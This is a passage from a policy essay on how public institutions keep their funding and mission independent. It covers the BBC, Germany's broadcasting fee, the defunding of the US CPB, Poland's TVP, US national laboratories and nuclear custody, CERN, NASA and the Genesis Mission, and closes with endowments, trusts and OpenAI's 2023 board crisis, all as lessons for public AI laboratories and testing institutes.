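By 8 December 2026, the government had not published the White Paper that will contain its decisions. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said that day that it would appear before Christmas, according to Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026). She had ruled out only full commercialisation and funding from general taxation. One option is to make subscribers to Netflix and similar services pay the licence fee. Timson's *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?* (2026) reports that this idea split the cabinet and that the Trump administration objected that it would harm American companies. A levy on every household is now under discussion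 again.

New duties could also squeeze the BBC's budget. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warns in *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) that ministers must either fund any new responsibilities or accept that the BBC will do less elsewhere. The 2010 and 2015 settlements give the committee good reason to worry.

### Germany puts experts and judges between politicians and the money

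The Nazis had used radio for propaganda. To prevent a repeat, the people who rebuilt German broadcasting after the war made it the responsibility of the states rather than the federal government. When Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tried to set up a federally owned television company, the Federal Constitutional Court struck the plan down on 28 February 1961. The Court has since shaped the system through a long series of rulings. *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz* (Jäckel, 2026) traces their history. The Court interprets the constitution's guarantee of broadcasting freedom to mean that the state may not control public broadcasters and must give them enough money to do their job.

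Each household pays a monthly fee, whether or not it owns a television. The states set it in four steps:

1. The broadcasters (ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio) report how much money they need to carry out the tasks that the law gives them.
2. A commission of 16 independent experts, known by its German initials KEF, checks whether these plans are economical and recommends a fee. Each state names one expert.
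3. The state governments write the fee into a treaty, which all 16 state parliaments must approve.
4. If the states want a lower fee than KEF recommends, they must give reasons that the Court can review, such as an unreasonable burden on households. The broadcasters can challenge them there.

This procedure goes back to a ruling of 22 February 1994, in which the Court held that politicians may not use the fee to influence programmes. In 2005 the states set the fee at €17.03, 21 cents below KEF's recommendation. On 11 September 2007 the Court found their reasons inadequate, but it did not make them pay the difference.

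In 2021 the Court went further and ordered a fee increase itself. KEF had recommended raising the fee from €17.50 to €18.36 starting in January, and 15 states had agreed. But in Saxony-Anhalt, the governing Christian Democrats were about to vote against the rise alongside the far-right AfD, so the state's premier withdrew the bill, which blocked the rise for the whole country. By the time the Court issued its order on 20 July, the broadcasters had lost the extra income for more than six months.

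The Court has also limited political influence on broadcasters' boards. In 2009 politicians on ZDF's administrative council blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, whom the director-general wanted to keep. Two states then challenged ZDF's rules before the Court. At the time, 44% of the 77 members of ZDF's main supervisory council were politicians or others close to the state. On 25 March 2014 the Court capped this share at one third on each of ZDF's supervisory bodies. It also barred governments from having a decisive say in choosing the other members, most of whom come from churches, unions, charities and similar groups. Parties can still win allies among these members, but a party can no longer take control of the council by winning one election.

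Even this system is prone to delay. KEF recommended a fee of €18.94 from January 2025, but this time several states refused. ARD and ZDF complained to the Court in late 2024. The Court heard the case in June 2026 and has since postponed its ruling until early 2027, according to SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026), so the fee remains at €18.36. The 58-cent shortfall is about 3% of the fee, or roughly €275 million a year, based on the 2025 fee income of €8.72 billion reported in dpa-AFX's *Erträge aus Rundfunkbeitrag sinken um 20 Millionen Euro* (2026). KEF has meanwhile lowered its recommendation to €18.64 from 2027, which the states can take as a sign that they were right to hesitate. A proposed reform would let a new fee take effect unless enough states objected, but some states oppose that too.

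Voters can indirectly lower the compulsory charge of almost €9 billion a year, contrary to the more basic complaint that electing different politicians can't reduce it. State parliaments decide what the broadcasters are for and can order them to run fewer channels, as they recently did. That reduces the costs KEF has to allow for. The broadcasters have a form of instrument independence, because politicians set the task in public and experts work out the cost. This makes it harder for politicians to disguise a punishment for hostile coverage as a saving.

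### How the United States withdrew money it had already promised

In 1967 Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) as a private nonprofit. It passed most of its money on to local radio and television stations. The president nominated its nine directors and the Senate confirmed them, but no more than five could come from one party. The law also forbade federal officials to direct or control the CPB.

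Richard Nixon, who thought public television was biased against him, vetoed a two-year funding bill in 1972. Congress later began approving money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) two years in advance. The House of Representatives faces an election every two years, so a Congress angry about a programme would normally be cutting a budget that took effect after the next election. But Congress could also cancel money it had already approved, and in 1995 it took back part of the CPB's advance funding.

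In 2025 Congress cancelled all of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's (CPB's) federal funding for the next two years. That spring President Trump had tried to remove three of the CPB's directors, which led to a lawsuit, and had ordered the corporation to stop funding NPR and PBS, the national radio and television networks. The White House asked Congress for the cancellation in June. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome opposition, but a 1974 budget law allows this kind of request to pass with a simple majority. The Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213. Trump signed it on 24 July.

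The law took back about $1.1 billion that was meant to last from October 2025 to September 2027. This left less than ten weeks' notice instead of two years.

Most of the CPB's staff left at the end of September. The corporation still existed in law, and the board could have kept it dormant in the hope that a later Congress would restore its funding. Instead, the board announced in January 2026 that it had voted to dissolve the corporation. The directors feared that a dormant CPB would be open to political manipulation and could expose staff and board members to legal attacks. Their fear was reasonable, because the president would still have nominated new directors, who would have inherited a trusted name and a role in federal law. Dissolving the corporation kept it out of hostile control, but a future Congress that wants to fund public broadcasting will have to create a new way to distribute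 the money.

NPR, PBS and most local stations were still on air when the Corporation for Public Broadcasting closed, because they also raise money from listeners, sponsors and universities. Federal money typically made up 10% to 15% of a station's income, but some rural stations had few alternatives and relied on it for more than half, so they suffered most.

### Poland's broadcaster changed hands within weeks

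Poland shows how quickly a government can take over a broadcaster's management. The country's constitution provides for a National Broadcasting Council to protect the public interest in broadcasting, and ordinary law gave the council control of appointments at TVP, the public broadcaster.

Poland's Law and Justice party took office in November 2015. On 30 December the lower house of parliament passed a short law that ended the terms of the managers and supervisory board of TVP, the public television broadcaster, and let the treasury minister appoint their successors. The president signed it on 7 January 2016, and the next day the minister put Jacek Kurski, a veteran Law and Justice politician, in charge of TVP. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament could not exclude the National Broadcasting Council from these appointments. By then parliament had given the power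 to make them to a new body with a Law and Justice majority, and the government left that body in place.

A generous budget can be a sign that the government has captured a broadcaster, just as a cut can. In 2020 the Polish government gave public broadcasters almost two billion zloty, and international observers of that year's presidential election concluded that TVP had acted as a campaign tool for the incumbent.

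The takeover was also hard to reverse lawfully. Donald Tusk's coalition, which wanted to restore impartial news, won power in 2023, but the president, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto any new media law. In December the culture minister used the state's powers as TVP's owner to dismiss its management, on doubtful legal grounds. When the president vetoed the broadcaster's funding, the minister put the company into liquidation, a procedure meant for closing businesses, but kept it running. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had criticised the first takeover, also questioned the legality of the second.

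### Does stronger law make broadcasters more independent?

The political scientist Chris Hanretty compared 36 public broadcasters in *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2010). He measured their actual independence by the turnover of their chief executives, much as he and Koop later did for regulators. Broadcasters with stronger legal protection were more independent by this measure.

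Hanretty's book *Public Broadcasting and Political Interference* (2011) adds an explanation from the history of broadcasters in Britain, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Denmark. Where a country had a large market for news, newspapers and news agencies had already trained many journalists in common professional standards. Broadcasters hired these journalists and turned the standards into written rules. When a minister complained about a programme, managers could then point to a rule that the programme had followed. At Italy's broadcaster, Rai, by contrast, channels were closely tied to particular parties from the 1970s, under a system of dividing them up that Italians called *lottizzazione*.

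This evidence comes from only 36 broadcasters, and countries with large news markets also tend to be richer and have older democracies, which might explain the result. The measure also counts departures that had little to do with politicians, such as George Entwistle's resignation in 2012 after 54 days as the BBC's director-general, following serious failures in its journalism. It doesn't include funding, so the BBC could score well while its income shrank.

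### Who decides the money and who can change the rules

| Broadcaster or funder | Who decides its income | How the rules can change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | UK ministers | Ministers draft a new Charter | Income has shrunk, but no government has taken over its news |
| ARD and ZDF | 16 state parliaments, starting from KEF's figure | All 16 states agree a treaty, within limits set by the Court | The Court enforced a rise in 2021, and the next is two years late |
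| CPB | Congress | Congress passes a law, with a simple majority enough to cancel funding | It lost all its federal money and dissolved |
| TVP | Polish government and parliament | Parliament passes an ordinary law | A new government replaced its managers within two months |

Germany's system has held up best because politicians who want to pay less have to argue against a published funding figure, and a court can overrule them. In the United States and Poland, the politicians who wanted to break the protections had the power to change them. Advance funding for the US Corporation for Public Broadcasting delayed a cut only as long as Congress chose to respect it.

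A constitutional court is not enough by itself. The German states obeyed their constitutional court's 2021 ruling, but the Polish government kept its new appointments body after losing in Poland's constitutional court in 2016. This contrast fits Hanretty and Koop's finding that the rule of law matters more than the wording of a statute. The European Media Freedom Act adds some protection. Its rules on public broadcasters, which have applied since August 2025, require EU countries to give them adequate and predictable funding and to limit early dismissals of their heads. No national parliament can repeal the Act, but Polish managers lost their jobs within days, and enforcement through European courts could take years.

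A parliament can also get around rules on dismissal by replacing the institution. In 2024 Slovakia's parliament abolished the public broadcaster, RTVS, and set up a new one, STVR, in its place. This ended the director-general's term early without anyone having to prove misconduct. A law that allowed the head of an AI institute to be removed only for cause would not protect them against this unless it also made the institute hard to abolish.

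Germany's method of setting the fee would be harder to use for frontier AI. KEF can estimate the cost of a television channel several years ahead because the channel's tasks are fairly stable. The compute an AI laboratory needs depends on what its competitors spend, so a four-year budget could be far too small within a year. An institute that only tests models has more predictable costs, so an expert commission could plausibly set its budget.

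The BBC has survived with weaker legal protection than German broadcasters, partly because abolishing it would be unpopular. About 94% of British adults use its services in an average month, and more than 600,000 people had signed a petition against the streaming proposal by 1 December (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*). But the petition was against paying more, so the public that protects the BBC from closure can also make it harder to fund. An AI testing institute has no such audience, and most people would not notice if its budget were halved.

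## Can a national laboratory keep its technology out of military control?

Politicians press central banks for lower interest rates and broadcasters for kinder coverage. National laboratories also face pressure from armed forces, which want some of what they make. The American laboratories have long faced this pressure. They grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and civilian agencies have owned them since 1947.

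### Who owns a laboratory and who runs it

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Sixteen are known as government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories because the government owns the site, while a university, a non-profit organisation or a company runs it under contract and employs the staff. Stanford University runs SLAC, a particle physics laboratory in California, and a subsidiary of the engineering company Honeywell runs Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons.

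The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015), ordered by Congress, reported that the laboratories had more than 55,000 staff and a combined budget of $14.3 billion in 2014. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, had about 45% of that money. The commission thought that having contractors run laboratories gives the government access to exceptionally skilled people and lets it move quickly into new fields. It also thought that the one laboratory run by civil servants produced weaker research than the best of the others.

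In principle, the department decides what a laboratory works on and the contractor decides how to do the work. This is a form of instrument independence, but a laboratory's goals are much less stable than an inflation target because the department and Congress can change them in each year's budget.

### What the federal rules protect

The 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, a legal category that also includes NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several institutes that work for the Defense Department. The codified rule, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, requires each centre to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence". A centre must be free of organisational conflicts of interest, such as the operating company standing to profit from the centre's advice. It must also disclose its affairs fully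 to its sponsoring agency. In return it gets access to sensitive government data and suppliers' trade secrets, which it may not use to compete with private firms.

The government is rewriting all its purchasing rules, and interim versions are in force while formal rule-making continues, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. The interim text on research centres, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the duties of objectivity and disclosure. It encourages long relationships between centres and their sponsors, on the theory that continuity attracts good staff and helps a centre stay objective. An agreement can last at most five years, but the sponsor can renew it any number of times.

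Before each renewal the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the centre has kept its objectivity and independence. The agency with the most opportunity to pressure the centre therefore also judges its independence.

These rules protect scientific independence, the freedom to reach an honest finding and report it, but not independence of purpose. A Livermore physicist can report that a warhead is deteriorating, but Livermore cannot decide to stop working on them, because a centre's sponsor defines its mission. The sponsor can change that mission without the centre's consent, though it must publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, invite comments and tell the White House science office. If the sponsor loses interest, another agency can take over the centre, or it closes.

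Congress has given the weapons laboratories stronger protection for unwelcome findings. A 2002 law requires the three directors to each report every year on whether the nuclear weapons in their care are still safe and reliable. The secretaries of energy and defense can attach comments but must pass the reports to the president unchanged, and the president must send them on to Congress.

The laboratories receive most of their income for specific purposes, but each can spend a small part of its budget on research that its own scientists propose, up to a ceiling that Congress sets. The commission wanted a ceiling equivalent to 6%, because laboratories use this money to enter new fields and to recruit.

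### Control by budget line and inspection

Even the laboratories' freedom to decide how to do the work has been weakened. The commission concluded that trust between the department and many laboratories had broken down, and that the department was micromanaging them. Its best evidence was how finely the budget was divided. For 2014 Congress made one appropriation for nuclear weapons work and divided it into 70 programme lines. The department split these into 321 accounting codes, which became 1,278 pots of money at the sites. Including unspent money from earlier years, there were 2,369 pots to manage. The Office of Science, which oversees ten mostly civilian laboratories, turned 26 programme lines into 1,054 pots.

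A laboratory director who finds a better approach halfway through the year may not have money for it in the right budget category. For weapons work, moving more than $5 million or 10% of a main budget category, whichever was lower, required approval from Congress, which took three to six months.

Inspections added to the burden. The department's local office at Livermore did more than 1,000 walk-throughs a year on top of its formal assessments. An earlier task force had counted six groups with some role in managing a laboratory. The department had also written its own rules for low-risk matters such as human resources, where ordinary state or industry standards would have been enough.

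The commission blamed both the laboratories and the department. Laboratories had hidden problems from the department, had not disclosed their contacts with Congress and had started programmes "below the radar". Relations were better at some of the science laboratories. Where the department trusted a laboratory's own monitoring, some local offices had halved their staff.

The figures show heavy control in one year, but they can't show that control was growing. That claim rests on interviews and earlier reviews. The commission counted more than 50 such reviews over four decades, with strikingly similar complaints, so the problem may be permanent rather than growing.

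Not everyone agrees that close departmental control is a problem. POGO's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, a watchdog group's reply, notes that the three weapons laboratories had incurred two-thirds of the financial penalties in the system over 20 years. Los Alamos had 76 reported thefts in one year, and Sandia had repeatedly and illegally used public money to lobby the federal government. Inspectors visit the weapons laboratories more often, so they would find more faults there even if standards were equal. But the lobbying is serious because a contractor was using the laboratory's money to influence the government that was supposed to supervise it. Loosening a department's control can therefore leave more room for a company to capture the laboratory.

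### Who held the atomic bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave America's nuclear programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the Army's laboratories, factories and bombs on 1 January 1947. The Act made defence the AEC's "paramount objective", so it was never meant to be a peaceful institution. The argument that followed was about who should physically hold the finished weapons.

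The Act also let the president order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so the military could obtain them by persuading the president, without a change in the law.

In July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal tried to have custody of atomic bombs transferred from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to the military. The military argued that a surprise attack might leave no time for a handover, that crews needed to be familiar with the weapons they would use, and that it was dangerous to divide responsibility for a weapon between two organisations. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the atomic bomb was unlike any other weapon and that civilian custody supported the president's control over its use. He added that early bombs needed constant attention from specialists and that the AEC's scientists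 were still improving them. President Truman sided with the AEC. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

The AEC's hold on the bombs was already weaker than it looked. Soldiers guarded the storage sites, and military teams assembled the bombs in exercises. The main physical safeguard was that the AEC kept the nuclear cores apart from the bomb casings, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion without them.

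The Korean War ended the AEC's monopoly. In the summer of 1950 Truman let the Air Force station bomb casings abroad without their nuclear cores. In April 1951, fearing that China or the Soviet Union would widen the war, he gave the Air Force nine complete bombs. The United States had 299 nuclear weapons at the end of 1950 and 438 a year later, so the nine bombs were only 2% or 3% of the total, but the rest followed in stages.

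| Date | Decision | Share in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| January 1947 | The AEC takes over the Army's bombs | None |
| July 1948 | Truman refuses the military's request | None |
| April 1951 | Truman hands over nine bombs | 2–3% |
| September 1952 | Truman accepts that the military should hold the weapons kept overseas and some of those at home | A minority |
| 1953–1961 | Eisenhower spreads weapons among bases and ships | A clear majority by 1959, around nine-tenths by early 1961 |
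| 1967 | Johnson transfers the remaining finished weapons | All |

The later proportions are approximate. The Pentagon's account, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Atomic Energy, 1978), is heavily redacted and lacks exact numbers in many places.

President Eisenhower had a strong military reason for the transfers. Bombs in a few central stores were an easy target, and spreading them among many bases would let them survive a Soviet attack and be ready sooner. For several years the AEC kept custody of the largest hydrogen bombs even when they were on military bases. But its representative at a base was often a military officer, who held the weapons on its behalf, so the AEC had formal independence from the military but very little in practice.

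By the late 1950s, the AEC's own technical success had also made Lilienthal's practical argument obsolete, though it had been one of the best reasons for the agency's role. The laboratories were designing weapons with the core sealed inside. These needed much less maintenance, so they no longer required a resident specialist, and they had no separate core for a civilian to withhold.

Civilians kept some control over the use of the bombs after losing custody of them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, developed by Sandia, for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, so that troops who held a weapon could not fire it without a code from higher up. The civilian agency also kept the design and manufacture of weapons, which the Energy Department still controls. But the agency lost the power to refuse the military the bombs by keeping them in its own vault. That power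 had depended on each president's willingness to leave them there.

### Two civilian rules that lasted

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a much firmer rule. Its founding Convention, which governments signed in 1953, states that it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. CERN is still a civilian laboratory more than 70 years later.

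The think tank Chatham House credits much of CERN's independence to its legal form. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with its own privileges and immunities, and governments pay it directly. Each member state has one vote on its council, whatever the state's size, and sends two delegates, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. Chatham House argues that these arrangements protect CERN from political pressure in a way that is impossible even for national laboratories, which appeals to those who want a "CERN for AI".

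CERN's structure makes capture by a single government difficult. A defence minister who wanted to redirect the laboratory would have to win over other countries' delegates, and every member state would have to agree to change the Convention. But the members can still act on political grounds when they agree. In March 2022 the council suspended Russia's observer status over the invasion of Ukraine.

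No government has seriously tried to break the military clause in CERN's Convention, so its survival is weak evidence that the wording would stop one that did. CERN's founders considered a nuclear reactor but dropped the idea and concentrated on particle accelerators, which had little to offer a weapons programme. France and Britain developed their bombs in national institutions and had no reason to fight over CERN.

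The duty to publish probably helped more than the ban. An army gains little by controlling a laboratory whose results its enemies can read. A public AI laboratory could copy this by releasing its model weights, as the Swiss universities do with Apertus. That would stop any one military from having the model to itself, but every military could use it.

The United States took another approach with space, which had enormous military value from the start. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 created NASA as a civilian agency and declared that activities in space should serve peaceful purposes. It left weapons systems, military operations and national defence to the Defense Department, and let the president decide who should run any disputed programme. It also required NASA to share discoveries of military value with the defence agencies.

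Spy satellites went to the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency, so the armed forces could leave NASA alone and still get what they most wanted from space. This split allowed NASA to grow without having to defeat the military. In 1960 NASA even took over the Army's best rocket engineers, Wernher von Braun's team in Alabama.

The separation between the civilian and military space programs broke down when both needed the same vehicle. NASA needed the Air Force's support to get the Space Shuttle approved in the early 1970s, and Air Force requirements helped determine the size of the shuttle's cargo bay and the shape of its wings. Between 1985 and 1992, NASA flew about ten shuttle missions dedicated to the Defense Department, most of them largely secret.

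The Space Act's text mattered more than CERN's military clause because it settled a real contest between a civilian agency and the armed forces. But it worked best when civilian and military work needed different equipment. An agency can build a Moon lander without building a spy satellite. A frontier AI model is more like the shuttle, since the same system can analyse proteins for a hospital and intercepted messages for an intelligence service. A rule dividing AI projects into civilian and military would not settle who controls the model they share.

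### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the largest attempt to bring AI into the American laboratories, makes no such division. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 by executive order. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to link the laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and outside cloud services in one system called the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers will use it to train scientific AI models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and direct robotic laboratories.

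The order gives politicians control of the agenda. The secretary of energy proposes at least 20 scientific challenges, and the president's science adviser reviews the list and coordinates an expanded version with other agencies. The secretary updates it every year to reflect the administration's research priorities, among other things. The secretary may also put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations, and the Department of Energy chose Darío Gil, its under secretary for science. Laboratory directors have no formal vote on the list, and the annual progress report goes to the president.

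This is consistent with the rules on research centres, which leave the mission to the sponsor. It also means a new president could redirect the whole programme with a new order. The current order creates no rights that a laboratory, a scientist or anyone else could enforce in court.

The Genesis Mission includes military work by design. The order lists national security among the mission's aims and national security sites among its resources. The six fields the order names are mostly civilian or dual-use, such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. But the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that the Department of Energy made national security one of three main areas, alongside energy and basic science. The nearly 300 projects in the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis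 Mission Projects Selected* (2026) cover all three.

The three weapons laboratories were using AI companies' models before Genesis began. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three of them. The Genesis order does not let a laboratory refuse a military use of the platform. Anthropic sought that kind of limit in its dispute with the Pentagon.

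Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have also pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium that supports the mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Credits are less useful to a laboratory than cash, because it can spend them only on the donor's products. Scientists who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch when the credits run out. The order requires the department to set policies on who owns the resulting inventions and to structure partnerships for the greatest public benefit, but the department decides what counts as public benefit.

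Genesis may also change what the laboratories do with their existing budgets. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Gil has disputed reports that the department is diverting research funds to the mission. If the department did divert funds, it could change what scientists work on without ordering them to, because a physicist whose grant had moved to an AI project would have to move with it to stay funded.

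### A national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes using the same legal model to test AI. A new federally funded centre under the Commerce Department would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, look for security flaws, help to write international standards and advise on exports. Commerce already has a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but civil service rules make it hard to recruit. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times as much or more. A contractor could pay more than the government does.

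The proposal describes a prototype with a few dozen people, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full version. The think tank compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Researchers in either version would mostly study models that companies had already trained, and would not train frontier models themselves. Their work would still require millions of dollars' worth of computing a year.

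A civilian sponsor would give the laboratory some distance from the military. The Defense Department, by contrast, sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, whose AI research concentrates on defence. The Commerce laboratory would still do security work, including checking whether models reveal dangerous information about biological weapons, finding flaws in foreign systems and judging which technologies need export controls. Some of its staff would need security clearances. None of this is weapons development, but intelligence services would be as interested as export officials in a newly discovered flaw in a foreign model.

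The Commerce Department would set the laboratory's goals, which the proposal takes from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The laboratory would look for faults in American AI models while supporting a department that wants to sell them abroad. The usual rules don't cover this conflict. They would prevent the contractor from holding a financial interest in the laboratory's findings, but if the laboratory found a serious weakness in a leading American model during a trade negotiation, the government would have its own interest in keeping it quiet.

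The think tank describes such centres as independent of commercial interests. Their legal duties are independent, but this centre would work closely with AI companies on standards and, like AISI, would need the companies' cooperation to examine models before release.

Setting up a centre of this kind typically takes 12 to 18 months. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA must report to Congress and wait 60 days before they fund a new one. Commerce does not face this requirement, but it would still need Congress to provide the money. When Congress funds the centre, it could also adopt the rule that governs the weapons laboratories' annual reports. The director would send test results to Congress, and Commerce officials could add objections but could not change the findings.

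## Does an endowment or a trust make an institution independent?

A national laboratory has to accept its sponsor's goals because the sponsor sets its budget every year. An endowment, a fund that the institution owns and invests, removes that dependence. The institution spends part of the returns and needs no one else to approve its budget. A trust can also protect an institution, by giving people with no financial stake in a company the right to choose its directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a wealthy charity as its parent, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a trust that elects most of its board.

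### How an endowment works

An endowed institution sets its budget with a spending rule:

annual budget = spending rate × value of the fund

If the investments return 7% a year and the institution's costs rise by 3%, it can spend about 4% of the fund every year without running it down. Markets are less steady, so many institutions smooth their spending. Under a rule that Yale popularized, last year's budget determines 80% of the new one and the fund's value determines the other 20%. A 25% fall in the markets then cuts the next budget by about 5%.

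The trustees usually choose their own successors, so no minister or company appoints them. The law binds them to the purpose in the founding document, and a regulator or court can act if they ignore that purpose.

The Wellcome Trust in London is one of the largest examples. Henry Wellcome left his drug company to the trust when he died in 1936. The trust had investments worth £37.6 billion in September 2024 and spent about £1.6 billion that year, mostly on health research. Its governors appoint new governors. It can plan far ahead, and in 2018 it borrowed £750 million for 100 years.

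The Howard Hughes Medical Institute in Maryland has about $25 billion. It employs leading biologists while they continue to work at their universities, and gives each of them about $11 million over a renewable seven-year term. They can change the direction of their research during the term without applying for a new grant.

The early history of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute shows that an endowment doesn't protect an institution from its own trustees. Howard Hughes founded it in 1953, gave it all of Hughes Aircraft, a large military contractor, and made himself the only trustee. For years it spent little on research relative to the company's value, and the tax authorities suspected that it was a tax shelter. Hughes died in 1976 without leaving a valid will. In 1984 a Delaware court appointed a board of trustees, which sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors the next year for about $5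 billion. The institute became the independent funder it is today only after these changes.

### What it would cost to endow a frontier laboratory

A proposed European public laboratory would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–12 billion a year. Covering that from an endowment with a 4% annual spending rate would require roughly €250–290 billion, about six times the size of Wellcome's endowment.

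Leading companies spend much more than this. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September. An endowment paying out 4% a year would need about $1.8 trillion to cover that. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers, whom an endowed laboratory might not have.

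The 4% rule also assumes that costs rise slowly. If the fund returns r a year and costs grow by g, then:

fund needed = first-year budget ÷ (r − g)

For a first-year budget of €10 billion and a 7% return, the result depends heavily on g:

| Yearly rise in costs | Fund needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | €250 billion |
| 5% | €500 billion |
| 6% | €1 trillion |
| 7% or more | No fund is large enough |

Frontier costs have risen much faster than 7%. The think tank CFG, which wants Europe to build its own laboratory, says in *Frontier AI initiative* that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 every year. At that rate, a budget of €10 billion becomes €35 billion in the second year and €122 billion in the third, and a €250 billion fund runs out during the fourth. Such growth can't last, since after six years the laboratory would need roughly the annual output of the European Union. But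 cost growth would have to slow enormously before an endowment could keep up.

An endowment works better for a laboratory that doesn't try to stay at the frontier, because any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. If chip prices stay the same, a model that costs €1 billion to train today would cost about €125 million in two years.

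Together, these two rates give a rough price for being behind. Last year's best model cost 3.5 times less than this year's, and a year of better methods has since made it about 2.8 times cheaper to reproduce. Matching the frontier of a year ago therefore costs about a tenth as much as matching today's, and matching the frontier of two years ago costs about a hundredth. If L is the laboratory's lag in years, then:

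9.9ᴸ = cost of today's frontier model ÷ laboratory's training budget

A laboratory with a flat budget would fall about six and a half months further behind the frontier each year, although its models would keep improving. This estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and both rates could change. Still, an endowment could plausibly support a public model for schools or hospitals indefinitely, though it could not keep a public body at the frontier for long.

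An oversight body would be much easier to endow. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a testing laboratory whose full version would cost perhaps $130 million a year. A fund of $3.25 billion, about an eighth of what the Howard Hughes institute has, would cover that. Computing for tests could become more expensive, and companies could still refuse access to their models, but no politician could threaten the laboratory's budget.

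### What Harvard's endowment could and could not do

Harvard has the largest university endowment in the world, worth $53.2 billion in mid-2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded changes to how the university hired staff, admitted students and disciplined protesters, along with audits of its departments for "viewpoint diversity". Harvard refused on 14 April. Within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in multi-year research grants.

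Harvard could not easily use its endowment to replace federal research funding, even though that funding came to about $690 million a year, a little over 1% of the endowment. The endowment consists of more than 14,000 separate funds, and donors have restricted about four-fifths of it to particular purposes, so a gift for a chair in Greek can't pay for a cancer laboratory. Much of the money is also in private equity and hedge funds, which are slow to sell. The university already relied on the endowment for more than a third of its income, and spending more in one year would leave less for later years.

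Harvard therefore used its wealth mainly to keep operating while it challenged the freeze in court. It borrowed $750 million and set aside $250 million for researchers who had lost grants. On 3 September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the freeze was unlawful, and some of the money began to return that autumn. The government appealed in December. Harvard still ended its financial year with an operating deficit of $113 million, and it sharply cut the number of new PhD students.

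Columbia, with an endowment of about $15 billion, instead agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $220 million and accept an outside monitor, after the government had cancelled $400 million of its grants and frozen many more. Its smaller endowment may have made resistance harder, but the two universities also had different leaders and faced different accusations, which could also explain Columbia's decision.

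Congress then raised the tax on the endowments themselves. Since 2017 the richest private universities had paid 1.4% on their investment income. A law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 raised the rate to 4% for universities with more than $750,000 of endowment per student and 8% for those with more than $2 million, starting with tax years after 2025. Harvard expected to pay about $300 million a year. If an endowment returns 8%, an 8% tax on that income costs about 0.6% of the fund, or roughly an eighth of the annual budget a university gets from spending 5% of its endowment.

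The tax did not apply to research institutes or charitable foundations. But the version of the bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would also have raised a separate tax on the largest foundations from 1.39% to 10%. The Senate removed that part. A rich AI institute that angered a government would have to expect a similar attempt, and a tax on a whole class of wealthy institutions looks less like punishment than a cut to one institution's grant does.

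### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and later raised investors' money through a company that the nonprofit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not prevent employees from leaving, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to go to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of its members left.

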